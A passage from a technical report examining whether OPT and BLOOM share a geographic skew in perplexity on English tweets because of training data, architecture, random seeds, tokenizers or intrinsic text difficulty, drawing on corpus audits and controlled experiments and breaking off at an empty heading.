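Three sizes from each family give nine possible pairings of an OPT model with a BLOOM model, but these are not nine independent tests, because models in the same family share a corpus, tokenizer and activation function. Adding OPT 6.7B to the study would give a better estimate of how the OPT family performs, but it would not help to separate the effects of these three features, which would require more model families.

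The different sizes also don't show how much of a disagreement is due to chance. Two runs with the same corpus and settings produce different models if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial parameters and the order of the training text. To measure this variation, researchers have to repeat a run with new seeds. Comparing OPT 350M with OPT 2.7B doesn't isolate the seed's effects, because the models also differ in depth, width, learning rate and the placement of the normalization.

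Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, provide the repetition that the comparison of OPT and BLOOM lacks. Existing models differ in data, optimizer and design, which makes it hard to assess the data, so they trained 1,050 models from scratch, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and 3 seeds. For some corpora, changing only the seed could produce a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points in accuracy on most tasks, even among the largest models.

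That is large compared with the effects in BigScience's experiments, although averaging over 27 tasks removes much of the noise. If every task had a standard deviation of 2 points and the tasks varied independently, the standard deviation would be 2/√27, or 0.38, for the average and 0.54 for the difference between two such averages. The gain of 0.16 from SwiGLU could then easily be due to chance. The loss of 1.07 from switching to OSCAR would be about two standard deviations, and the gain of 1.99 from ALiBi would be nearly four.

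Perplexity is probably less noisy than accuracy. A small change in probability can flip a model's answer from right to wrong but changes the perplexity only slightly. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) reports a small model's perplexity, averaged over three runs on each of three corpora. On the web corpus FineWeb, the average was 19.52 and the standard deviation was 0.03.

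This suggests that chance does not explain gaps as large as the one between the United States and India. The close agreement among the OPT models is further evidence, since networks of different widths can't start from the same parameters. But a model's relative fit to Pakistan and Kenya could change from run to run even if its overall perplexity were very stable, and BLOOM 560M is a reason not to dismiss that possibility. Nobody seems to have measured the population skew of one model across several seeds.

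The large number of tweets allows a precise estimate of how well BLOOM 3B fits India, but not of how well the model would fit if BigScience trained it again with a new seed.

### What does a crossed experiment add?

A crossed experiment trains every architecture on every corpus, which fills in the missing cells of the table for Pakistan. Maslenkova and colleagues at M42, a health company in Abu Dhabi, ran one with GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They trained each architecture separately on HC4, which they assembled from medical and scientific texts, and on two general corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb. They trained each of the nine models on 89 billion tokens.

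The study is about ethnicity in medical prescriptions, not geography. The researchers took 72 descriptions of patients in pain, cut each one off after "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed", and measured the probability of various drug names coming next. They then added an ethnic group to the description and measured again. A model's score for a group is the number of drugs that became significantly more probable minus the number that became significantly less so. For the nine opioids, scores can range from −9 to +9. These are the results for American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

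| | HC4 | SlimPajama | FineWeb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −3 | −1 | −9 | −4.3 |
| Llama 3 | +9 | +6 | +8 | +7.7 |
| Mistral | +6 | −5 | −3 | −0.7 |
| Average | +4.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 | |

For this group, architecture mattered more than data. The averages for the architectures were 12 points apart, while those for the corpora were only about 5 points apart. Data mattered more for Asian patients. The medical corpus averaged about +2 and the general corpora about −3 and −4, while the averages for the three architectures were all between −2 and −0.7.

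The table also shows that the effects of architecture and corpus can cancel out. Llama 3 trained on SlimPajama and Mistral trained on HC4 both score +6, but Mistral trained on SlimPajama scores −5. Changing the architecture from Llama 3 to Mistral lowered the score by 11 points, and changing the corpus from SlimPajama to HC4 then raised it by 11. A researcher who had only the two models that score +6 might miss both effects.

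In another test, the same researchers had the models complete Wikipedia sentences about people and classified the completions as positive, neutral or negative. Here the corpora had more consistent effects. The models trained on HC4 usually wrote more neutrally than Wikipedia, and those trained on FineWeb tended to write more positively about every ethnic group. So even within one study, there is no single answer to whether architecture or data matters more for bias.

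The study has weaknesses as evidence about architecture. The networks are tiny, and the largest has 44% more parameters than the smallest (179 million versus 124 million), so some of the apparent effect of architecture may come from size. The researchers also made a new tokenizer for each corpus, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the tokenizer. Their significance tests only account for variation between the 72 descriptions, so some of the differences between cells could come from the random seed. The researchers don't know why the architectures behaved differently.

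Changing only the corpus can still change several things at once. To reduce gender bias, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*) added a copy of every sentence with a gendered word and swapped the gender in the copy. This also made the corpus about 59% larger. To check whether the extra text alone reduced the bias, they trained another model on the original corpus plus copies of the same number of random sentences. That model's bias fell only slightly, so most of the first model's improvement came from the swapped genders. A fair test of whether Indian text improves a model's fit to India would also need a comparison model with an equal amount of extra text from somewhere else.

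The usual objection to experiments like these is the compute they require, but that depends on the size of the models. Trhlik and colleagues needed just over 30 GPU-hours per run, compared with more than 500 for a standard model of the older BERT type. At that rate, crossing two architectures with two corpora and repeating each combination with three seeds would take 12 runs and about 360 GPU-hours, less than one run of the larger model. However, a model trained on 100 million words may not have the same skew as one trained on 300 billion tokens.

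### Does the corpus usually matter more than the architecture?

The best evidence on relative fit comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They took more than 6,000 snapshots of models at different points in training and plotted each one's loss on one kind of text against its loss on another. As a model improves, its snapshots trace a curve of roughly this form:

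loss on B ≈ K × (loss on A − E_A)^κ + E_B

E_A and E_B are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach on the two texts, and K and κ determine the shape of the curve.

This separates general ability from relative fit. Suppose A is a set of American tweets and B a set of Indian ones. A better optimizer might move a model along the same curve, so that it predicts both sets better. Its relative fit changes only if it moves to a different curve, where the same loss on the American tweets comes with a higher or lower loss on the Indian ones.

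Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the corpus, the tokenizer and the architecture one at a time, holding the other two constant. Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, while changing the tokenizer usually moved it only a little. Changing the architecture barely moved it, even between Llama, which uses attention, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. These two differ far more than OPT and BLOOM do. Model size, optimizer settings and the length of text the models could take in also had little or no effect.

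The researchers lacked the resources to train every combination, so they also used existing models. One group of these had a clearly different curve from the researchers' own models despite sharing their corpus and architecture, possibly because the networks store their vocabulary differently. The corpora also differed in subject and quality. The tests used general web text and multiple-choice questions, and none compared populations writing in the same language.

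If the result carries over to geography, it helps Dunn and colleagues' comparison, because the mismatches in position encoding, activation and normalization would have little effect on the skew. The corpora would then be the leading explanation for the disagreements between OPT and BLOOM. Their main finding would also be more surprising, because models trained on an English corpus and a multilingual one would normally be expected to fall on different curves.

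### Is geographic bias an exception?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *GEOBS* that geographic bias in some foundation models "might be more dependent" on architecture, meaning how well a model is suited to learning spatial patterns. They developed several scores for this bias, based on how a model's good and bad results are arranged on a map, and applied them to models that classify satellite images. Two of these were CROMA and SatMAE, foundation models already trained on large collections of images. CROMA was more accurate on three of the four datasets, but its errors were much more clustered. On the fMoW-sentinel dataset, one of the clustering scores was 448 for CROMA and 16 for SatMAE.

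Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but their comparison can't test it. CROMA and SatMAE came from different teams, and Wang and colleagues did not retrain them on the same images. The team that built SatMAE also introduced fMoW-sentinel, so the gap on that dataset may partly reflect what SatMAE had seen before. The comparison of OPT and BLOOM has a similar problem. Dunn and colleagues assume that a difference between those two families would come from the data, while Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference between their two models comes from the architecture, but neither group varied data and architecture separately.

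In another part of the same study, which is closer to a crossed experiment, Wang and colleagues tested five smaller models on several sets of location-labelled photographs. On one measure of how performance changes with distance, all five scored between 6.6 and 6.9 on the fMoW dataset and between 1.4 and 2.0 on iNat2018. Changing the model made little difference compared with changing the dataset, which favours data over architecture as the explanation. But each dataset supplied both the training and the test images, so the higher scores on fMoW could mean that its training images were geographically uneven, or that some of the places in its test set are harder for any model to classify.

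## How different were the two training corpora?

If the mismatches in architecture matter little, the value of comparing OPT with BLOOM depends on how much their training corpora differed. The corpora differed greatly in languages and sources, but the most important difference for explaining a geographic skew would be where the English text came from. Neither developer published that, so the evidence is indirect.

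### What did each corpus contain?

Facebook built OPT's corpus from five existing datasets. Zhang and colleagues put the total at 800 GB, nearly all of it English. They name the sources but don't give any source's share of the corpus.

BLOOM's corpus, ROOTS, contains 1.6 terabytes of text, according to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023). BigScience's volunteers chose and documented the sources for 62% of it. The other 38% comes from OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl. English makes up 30% of the text (485 GB), Simplified Chinese 16%, French 13%, Spanish 11% and computer code 11%.

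The English part of ROOTS is therefore about three-fifths the size of OPT's corpus. The gap was wider in training because OPT trained on its corpus more than once. BLOOM trained on roughly 100 billion English tokens, about a third as many as OPT, yet the two model families ended up with nearly the same skew.

This table sorts the main English sources by kind.

| Kind of text | OPT | ROOTS |
|---|---|---|
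| Web pages | Common Crawl, OpenWebText2, CC-Stories | OSCAR, 22 hand-picked websites |
| Reference works | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, Wiktionary, Wikivoyage and others |
| Books | BookCorpus, Project Gutenberg | Project Gutenberg, Book Dash |
| News | CCNews | Wikinews, Global Voices |
| Speech | OpenSubtitles | OpenSubtitles, transcribed talks |
| Patents | US patent office | US patent office |
| Academic papers | None listed | S2ORC, Royal Society Corpus, SciELO |
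| Official documents | None listed | United Nations, European Parliament |
| Forums and social media | Reddit, Hacker News | Stack Exchange |

### How much of the text is the same?

Some documents appear in both corpora. Both developers took their patent data from the Pile, and both used Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and OpenSubtitles, though possibly in different versions. Without knowing how much of OPT's corpus came from each source, nobody can calculate the overlap as a percentage.

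Both corpora take most of their web pages from Common Crawl, but from different crawls. OSCAR's pages come from the February 2021 snapshot. OPT's general web text comes from the Pile, released in 2020, so it must be older. Both corpora still lack whatever Common Crawl tends to miss. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus*, a 2024 paper, points out that Common Crawl isn't a representative sample of the web, though people sometimes describe it as the entire web.

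Tokenizers offer another way to compare corpora, because a tokenizer splits text that resembles its training text into fewer pieces than unfamiliar text. Laurençon and colleagues ran tokenizers trained on ROOTS, the Pile and C4 on each English source in ROOTS. The order of difficulty was nearly the same for the ROOTS and Pile tokenizers, while the C4 tokenizer split academic and technical text into unusually many pieces. By this measure, the English in ROOTS resembles the Pile more than it resembles C4. This is only loose evidence about OPT's training data, because OPT's developers left out parts of the Pile, partly because those parts made training unstable.

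Global Voices, which carries news about regions where English isn't the main language, was an exception. It was familiar to the ROOTS tokenizer but not to the other two, perhaps because ROOTS contains more English about those regions. But Global Voices also quotes people in their original languages, and a tokenizer trained on 46 languages would handle those quotations better anyway.

### How much social media text did each corpus include?

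The test texts were tweets, and neither developer lists an English Twitter dataset. OPT's corpus comes closer because it includes Reddit. Zhang and colleagues kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which cut that dataset by about two-thirds. They don't say how much data remained, but they mention the "significant presence of unmoderated social media discussions" in the training data.

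ROOTS has no English Reddit dataset. Its social media text comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and whatever social media pages OSCAR contained. BigScience's filters probably removed some of those pages, since they discarded any with very few words or a high proportion of special characters, including emojis.

So OPT was trained on far more informal online conversation, which may well have made it better at predicting tweets in general. Standardized perplexity does not show this advantage if it is the same for every population.

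Reddit could also have affected the skew, because it has more users in the United States than in any other country. OPT's corpus has a second connection to Reddit through OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to. *BLOOM* cites earlier work in which choosing pages this way led models to favour US-centric views. The scores support this explanation only weakly. The United States is the only one of the six countries with an English-speaking majority that OPT fits better than BLOOM does, relative to each model's average, and the difference is 0.16 standard deviations.

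### Did BigScience make its English more international?

The datasheet for OPT's corpus includes a standard question about whether the data are representative, with geographic coverage as an example. Facebook's answer explains how it filtered and combined the datasets but doesn't mention geography.

BigScience tried to cover more places. McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues (2022) write in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* that they wanted each language to include text from the regions where people speak it. Volunteers suggested sources at online events, including one on English in the Indo-Pacific. For English, the resulting catalogue lists 13 locations in North America, 13 in Europe, 10 in Asia, 6 in Africa, 5 in Oceania and 3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, plus 16 it describes as worldwide.

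The text is probably less balanced than these numbers. They are counts of catalogue entries, so a small local newspaper counts as much as a huge international archive, and some entries are organizations that might have text to offer. The volunteers also proposed websites to widen the geographic range of the English, Spanish, French and Chinese text. After cleaning, the hand-picked English websites came to 4.5 GB, less than 1% of the English in ROOTS. That much extra Indian text could have made a noticeable difference if India's share was only 1% or 2% to begin with, but the websites weren't all Indian, and one belonged to an Australian university. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus "still over-represents privileged voices and language varieties".

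The clearest geographic difference between the corpora is in languages other than English. ROOTS has about 71 GB of text in 13 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu, while OPT's corpus has almost none. (The figure overstates the amount of writing, because these scripts take more bytes per character than the Latin alphabet.) Yet BLOOM fits India slightly worse than OPT does, which suggests that the South Asian text didn't teach BLOOM about Indian life in a way that carried over to English. A likely reason is that a film star's name in Hindi script shares no tokens with the same name in English.

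Local languages might still explain some of the smaller disagreements between OPT and BLOOM. In 16 of the countries in the earlier table, most people aren't native English speakers. Five of these (China, France, India, Bangladesh and Malaysia) have a major language, or in Malaysia's case a close relative of one, with at least 18 GB of text in ROOTS. BLOOM's scores for these five average 0.16 lower than OPT's, which means a better fit. For the other 11, whose major languages have less than 3 GB or none, BLOOM's scores average 0.12 higher. With so few countries, the difference could be due to chance. The Netherlands is also an exception, with one of BLOOM's largest improvements over OPT even though ROOTS contains no Dutch dataset.

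### Where does English web text come from?

Since both corpora rely on Common Crawl, audits of other corpora built from it give a rough idea of their geography. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up the server locations of 175,000 random web addresses from C4 and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. They also compared four other countries with very large English-speaking populations. The table shows how many pages each country hosted for every 1,000 in the United States, next to the standardized perplexities from the study of OPT and BLOOM.

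| Country | Pages per 1,000 US pages | OPT 2.7B | BLOOM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 34 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1 | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Pakistan | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Nigeria | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

All four countries host far less text than the United States, and both models fit them worse. But among the four, India hosts about a hundred times as many pages as Nigeria, and both models fit Nigeria much better. Either the amount of local text doesn't explain why the models fit some of these countries better than others, or a server's location is a poor guide to who wrote the pages it hosts.

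A server's location is often a poor guide to where a website comes from. A company in Lagos may rent space on a server in Virginia, and large websites keep copies in several countries. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked 100,000 addresses from each of five corpora and found that most of the pages were on American servers, with most of the rest in other English-speaking countries. But if websites everywhere rent American servers, every audit of this kind will overstate the American share.

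Country domains, such as .in for India, have roughly the opposite problem. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) presents Dunn's collections of web pages and tweets. The web collection leaves out addresses such as .com that don't indicate a country. The paper warns that this over-represents countries like Estonia, where most websites use the national domain, and under-represents the United States, where most don't.

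A newer audit, *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), used more evidence but had the same problem. It tried to assign regions to the nearly 31 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, from their web addresses. Besides country domains, it used clues such as a language setting in the address and a table of sites whose regions could be inferred from earlier crawls, but it could label only 26% of the documents. In samples, its labels matched the server's location for 17% to 38% of pages, depending on the strength of the evidence. By this method, British English is the largest group in the collection, ahead of American English, probably because British sites tend to use .uk and American ones .com.

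One common method puts the United States far ahead of every other country, and another puts it behind Britain. Neither method can establish whether the American share of OPT's English was, for example, 40% or 70%. Looking at the language itself avoids the problem of location, and *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) reports that six corpora lean towards American forms, including BookCorpus, which is part of OPT's corpus, and Wikipedia, which is part of both training corpora.

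Al Ghussin and colleagues also counted documents by website. In about a third of their language-region groups, more than half of the documents came from a single site. A corpus could contain plenty of text from a country and still represent only one newspaper's house style, which might not help a model much in fitting tweets from people who live there.

### Do quality filters change the geography?

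Developers discard much of what a crawler collects, and a filter can remove more text from one place than from another without using any information about location. Language detection may have this effect. C4 includes only pages that a language detector classified as English with a probability of at least 99%, and a page that mixes English with Hindi or Tagalog is more likely to fail that test. BigScience set its own language filter to remove few documents.

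Another of BigScience's filters is more directly connected to the skew. To remove text that didn't look like natural language, Laurençon and colleagues trained a simple language model on the openings of Wikipedia articles and discarded OSCAR pages with very high perplexity. If Indian English has higher perplexity under a model of Wikipedia's English, a filter like this will remove more of it, leaving less of it to train a language model on. The researchers knew the filter could favour Wikipedia's style and had people fluent in each language choose lenient thresholds. Together, the filters removed 17% of OSCAR's English pages, but the published figures don't break this down by country.

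Word lists can have uneven effects too. C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, which cut about 8% of the documents and 21% of the tokens. Dodge and colleagues found that the filter removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English. BigScience told the people compiling its lists to include only words that are always sexual and to leave out insults and words about race or sexual orientation. Its lists removed only about 1% of documents.

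Filters might also change a corpus's geographic mix indirectly, by removing some topics more than others. *AboutMe* (2024), which used websites' self-descriptions to study filters for English text, found that removal rates depended heavily on a site's topic. If websites in one country are more often online shops and those in another are more often personal blogs, a filter that removes more shops than blogs will remove a larger share of the first country's sites.

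These effects make it harder to infer the geography of a finished corpus from the geography of Common Crawl. They could have made OPT's and BLOOM's corpora less alike, because the developers used different filters, or more alike, if both sets of filters tended to remove the same people's writing.

### Could the corpora have been too similar to show an effect?

Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. A cause that hardly varies within a sample can't explain much of the variation in that sample, just as smoking can't explain who gets lung cancer in a town where everyone smokes the same amount.

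Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the corpus is the only cause of the gap between a model's loss on American and on Indian text, and that the gap follows this rule:

gap in loss = 0.1 × ln(American share of the English / Indian share of the English)

The exponential of the gap is the ratio of the two perplexities. Four invented corpora would give these results.

| Invented corpus | American share | Indian share | Gap in loss | Extra perplexity on Indian text |
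|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 0.32 | 38% |
| B | 55% | 1.8% | 0.34 | 41% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| D | 50% | 10% | 0.16 | 17% |

In this example, the corpus causes the entire gap, but a researcher who compared only A and B might conclude that it has little effect. A and B are so similar that they would produce nearly the same skew even though the corpus effect is strong. Comparing A with C would reveal the effect.

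The same problem arises with more than two corpora. If r is the correlation between a cause and its effect across a wide range of cases, and u is the spread of the cause in a narrower sample as a fraction of its spread in the wide range, then the correlation in the narrower sample is usually about:

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose that, across all the corpora someone could build, the American share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and correlates with the size of the gap at 0.9. In a sample of corpora where the share's standard deviation is only 2 points, the correlation would fall to 0.20. Adding more model families to the comparison would therefore help little if their developers all got their English text from the same sources.

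Standardized perplexity makes a difference between corpora even harder to detect. Corpus D has five times as much Indian English as corpus A and half the gap in loss. If the gaps between all the other countries also halved, D's standardized scores would be almost the same as A's, because standardizing removes the overall spread. A comparison like Dunn and colleagues' could then miss a large improvement for India.

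The available evidence suggests that the training corpora of OPT and BLOOM were more similar than different. Both include a large amount of Common Crawl text and draw on several of the same archives, and the English websites that BigScience added to BLOOM's corpus for diversity were a tiny part of it. This judgement is based on the corpora's sources, because nobody seems to have measured where the text in either corpus came from geographically.

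Researchers could measure the difference at least roughly by running the same region-labelling program on the English pages in each corpus, wherever the web addresses survive. They can apply to BigScience for access to ROOTS, and the datasets behind OPT's corpus are public, although Facebook didn't release the combined version. The program would probably understate the American share of each corpus, but it would make similar mistakes on both, so the difference between the results would be more trustworthy than either one alone.

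## Could two models share a skew for reasons other than their training data?

OPT and BLOOM could have the same skew even if the geography of their training corpora were completely different. Dunn and colleagues tested both models on the same tweets, and tweets from some places may be harder for any model to predict.

### Why is some text hard for every model?

Suppose that after "I'm at the", the people of some city write "airport" half the time and "office" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has an average loss of 0.69. This is the lowest average loss any model can have over many such sentences, and it is called the entropy of the text. A model that gives "airport" 1/2 but "office" only 1/4, and spreads the rest over words that nobody there writes, has an average loss of 1.04. The extra 0.35 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the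 model's probabilities are from the population's.

The same split works for any text. If p stands for the population's probabilities and q for the model's:

expected loss = −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy, H(p), is the intrinsic difficulty of the text. It doesn't depend on q, so changing the developer's training corpus can change only the divergence.

Here is an invented example with two populations and two models. Losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

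| | Population A | Population B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Divergence from model 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Loss of model 1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Divergence from model 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Loss of model 2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |

Both models have a higher loss on B, but model 2 fits B better than it fits A. Its loss on B is higher only because B's text is less predictable. A researcher who saw only the losses would wrongly conclude that the two models share a skew against B.

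Comparing the two models on the same text removes the entropy. On B, their losses differ by 3.7 − 3.6 = 0.1, which is exactly the difference between their divergences. This is why intrinsic difficulty threatens only one of the two claims about training data from the start of this report. The departures of each model from the shared skew come from the divergences, but the shared part mixes divergence with entropy. (The cancellation is exact only if the models share a tokenizer, which OPT and BLOOM don't.)

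*What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) notes that a sentence may have a high loss because it is unusual or because the model failed to anticipate predictable words. The loss alone does not show how much each contributes. According to *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), nobody can separate the two without asking humans.

A model can predict some languages better than others without having trained on any of them. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a model only on artificial data, then showed it up to a million bytes of Wikipedia in each of six languages and measured how well it predicted what came next. By the end, its loss was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. The training data contained neither English nor Hindi, so an imbalance between them can't explain the differences. The paper attributes the differences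 to how computers store each script and to how predictable each language and its Wikipedia are.

### What could make tweets from one place harder to predict?

Dunn and colleagues' 250 keywords hold only a few things constant, since they make up about 6% of the words in a sub-corpus. The table lists some features of tweets that could raise or lower perplexity in particular places.

| Feature | Possible effect on perplexity | Does the keyword design control it? |
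|---|---|---|
| Mixing of languages | Raises it, because writers have more words to choose from | Partly, since the language filters remove tweets that are mostly in another language |
| Local names | Raise it if the model doesn't know them | No, apart from leaving out topical keywords |
| Unusual spelling | Raises it | Only for the keyword, so a tweet with "ppl" doesn't count for "people" |
| Short tweets | Raise it, because the model has less context | No, it fixes the number of tweets but not their length |
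| Bots | Probably lower it, because they repeat templates | Partly, since each tweet has to be unique |
| Language-identification errors | Raise it if foreign text gets through | Partly, since the researchers used two programs |
| Uneven splitting by the tokenizer | Could raise or lower it | No |

Language mixing could matter a lot in India. Suppose each word of a tweet has a 10% chance of being Hindi, whatever came before it, and that words are equally hard to predict within each language. Even a perfect model can't predict which language comes next, and this uncertainty adds −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats per word, which raises perplexity by 38%. Real writers switch languages less randomly, so the same amount of Hindi would raise perplexity by less.

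Dunn's earlier paper *Syntactic Variation Across the Grammar* (2023) describes English speakers in South Asia as almost always highly multilingual, speaking other languages at home. They also use English for different purposes than North Americans do. The keyword design can't remove that kind of difference, because tweets about different things can all contain the word "family".

The tweets in the study average about 16 words, so differences in length alone could produce a perplexity gap, as they apparently did between Gab and 4chan. Suppose a model's loss is 6 nats on each of the first five words of any tweet and 4 nats on each later word. A ten-word tweet then averages 5 nats per word, a perplexity of 148, and a twenty-word tweet averages 4.5, a perplexity of 90.

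Errors in language identification are most likely where people use English words in another language. One of the study's keywords is "via", which is also an Indonesian word. Indonesia has the most uneven scores of any country the paper lists, and misidentified Indonesian tweets might be part of the reason.

Intrinsic difficulty doesn't account for everything in the table. A perfect model of people in Manila would have learned the names of the city's streets and politicians, so a high loss on those names is mostly divergence, and more Filipino text in the corpus should reduce it. Language mixing involves both, because Hindi words may be unfamiliar to a model as well as inherently hard to predict.

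### How does the tokenizer affect the measurement?

Most tokenizers, including those of the leading model families, use byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, point out that a form missing from this sample can never become a single token. For example, "doing" may be one token, while "doin" is split into "do" and "in".

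At the same total probability, splitting text into more tokens lowers its perplexity, which makes a variety look easier. In the earlier example, a sentence with a total probability of 1/4096 had a perplexity of 8 when split into four tokens and 4 when split into six.

Splitting may also make words harder to predict, because the model has to learn to put the pieces back together, and Wegmann and colleagues suggest that this hurts performance. To test how much tokenizers matter, they trained versions of the model BERT with tokenizers built from medical abstracts, Wikipedia, tweets or a mixture of sources. The rules for dividing text into word-like chunks before any merging had the largest effect. But they measured accuracy on classification tasks, so we can't tell from their results which of the two effects on perplexity is larger.

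A tokenizer can also disadvantage some groups during training. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, warns that fixed token budgets can make a language seem harder to model than it is when the tokenizer splits its text into more pieces. The same number of tokens then contains less text.

Bits per byte avoids the problem of counting tokens. It divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

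bits per byte = total loss in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The total loss for that sentence is 8.3 nats, or 12 bits. If the sentence is 24 bytes long, the loss is 0.5 bits per byte with either tokenizer.

Magnusson and colleagues use this measure when they have to compare models with different vocabularies, but it makes some models score slightly worse than they should. A model could produce "raining" as "rain" plus "ing" or as "ra", "in" and "ing", and the measure counts only the split that the tokenizer makes, so it misses any probability the model gives to the others. The difference is usually under 0.5%, which is too small to account for a large skew.

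Comparing populations in bits per byte is more of a problem. "See you tomorrow" takes 16 bytes and "c u tmrw" takes 8. If a model needs 16 bits to predict each of them, the short version scores 2 bits per byte and the long one 1, though the message is the same. The script also matters. In the usual encoding, a Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character three, so a tweet with some Hindi in Devanagari has more bytes to divide by. Most importantly, bits per byte doesn't adjust for differences in entropy. It makes OPT's loss on Indian tweets comparable with BLOOM's, but we can't tell from either number how well a perfect model would do.

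### What do standardized scores hide?

Standardizing removes a tokenizer's overall effect on a model's perplexity, but not an effect that varies from place to place. It also removes the size of the skew, so the scores would stay the same if a corpus halved every gap. The scores do change when a model improves in only one place, as in these two invented models, with standardized scores in brackets.

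| Place | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | 20 (−1.22) | 20 (−1.34) |
| Middle | 30 (0) | 30 (+0.27) |
| Worst-fitting | 40 (+1.22) | 35 (+1.07) |

Model Y improves on model X only in the worst-fitting place, and the correlation between their scores is still 0.98. The middle place's score rises from 0 to 0.27, although its perplexity is the same in both models. A difference between OPT's and BLOOM's scores for one country can therefore come partly from differences in how well they fit other countries.

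High correlations are also less informative than they look when the texts differ in entropy. Suppose that two models' divergences have nothing in common, vary equally from place to place, and are unrelated to the entropy. The correlation between the models' losses is then:

r = variance of entropy / (variance of entropy + variance of divergence)

Intrinsic difficulty alone could produce the correlation of 0.90 between OPT and BLOOM in the country table, but only if it varied much more between countries than the models' misfit did. The standard deviation of the entropy would have to be three times that of the divergence. The same correlation could also arise if all the tweets were equally difficult and the two models misfit the same places, so the correlation alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

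Dunn and colleagues standardized their scores because they cared about the distribution of fit rather than its absolute level. That is reasonable for mapping one model's skew, but a researcher testing whether a corpus reduces the skew would also need the unstandardized gaps, preferably in bits per byte.

### Does the pattern appear in other kinds of text?

If the skew came only from peculiarities of Twitter, it should disappear in other writing. The best early test used the International Corpus of English, a project that the linguist Sidney Greenbaum introduced in 1991 to create comparable collections of national and regional Englishes. Local research teams follow common guidelines to build collections of about a million words each. Each collection is meant to be 60% speech, from sources such as conversations, classrooms and courts, and 40% writing, such as letters, school assignments and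 newspapers.

In 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* measured bits per byte on the nine cleanest collections and compared the results for four of them. The models fit the United States best, with East Africa (Kenya and Tanzania) only slightly behind, and fit India and Hong Kong clearly worse. All the models showed this tendency. OPT and BLOOM were among the most accurate on the corpus. The largest versions tested had 175 and 176 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as the largest models in the tweet study. The paper gives the order of the regions but no regional scores for OPT or BLOOM.

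The order partly matches the results for tweets, where the smaller OPT and BLOOM models also fit the United States much better than India, with Kenya and Tanzania in between. Bots and language-identification programs can't have caused the order in the text that researchers collected by hand. Hong Kong is harder to compare because the tweet study's country table includes it under China, which scores slightly better than the world average.

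But the comparison with the United States has a serious flaw. Magnusson and colleagues, who once included the same data in their own benchmark, note that the American collection contained only written text. The others also had transcribed speech, with its hesitations and unfinished sentences. Suppose a model averages 1.3 bits per byte on speech and 0.9 on writing, wherever they come from. It would average 1.14 on a collection with 60% speech and 0.9 on one with only writing, which would look like a large advantage for American English. The missing American conversations are in the Santa Barbara Corpus of Spoken American English, which *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* used in 2020.

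This flaw doesn't affect the gap between East Africa and India, since both collections include speech, but formatting differences might. *DiaLLM* (2026), which trained newer models on 18 varieties from the corpus, kept 99.8% of the East African tokens after cleaning, 41.5% of the Indian ones and 37.1% of those from Hong Kong. The 2022 evaluation cleaned its text differently and left in the tags that mark each speaker. Still, the two collections on which its models did worst also lost the most in *DiaLLM*'s cleaning, so leftover markup, as well as Indian English itself, may have contributed to the models' poor performance on the Indian collection.

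An error in preparing another dataset could have skewed every model's results in the same way. The 2022 evaluation also tested models on American tweets. OPT's largest version scored 1.51 bits per byte on tweets in white-aligned English and 2.11 on those in African American English, and every other model had a gap in the same direction. Magnusson and colleagues later found that a loading error had turned the emojis into strings of hexadecimal code. Any model would have trouble predicting those strings, so if one group used more emojis, the error would have widened or narrowed the gap for all models. The error probably doesn't explain the whole gap, which fits other evidence about African American English, but changing the training corpus would not have revealed it.

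### Can researchers measure intrinsic difficulty?

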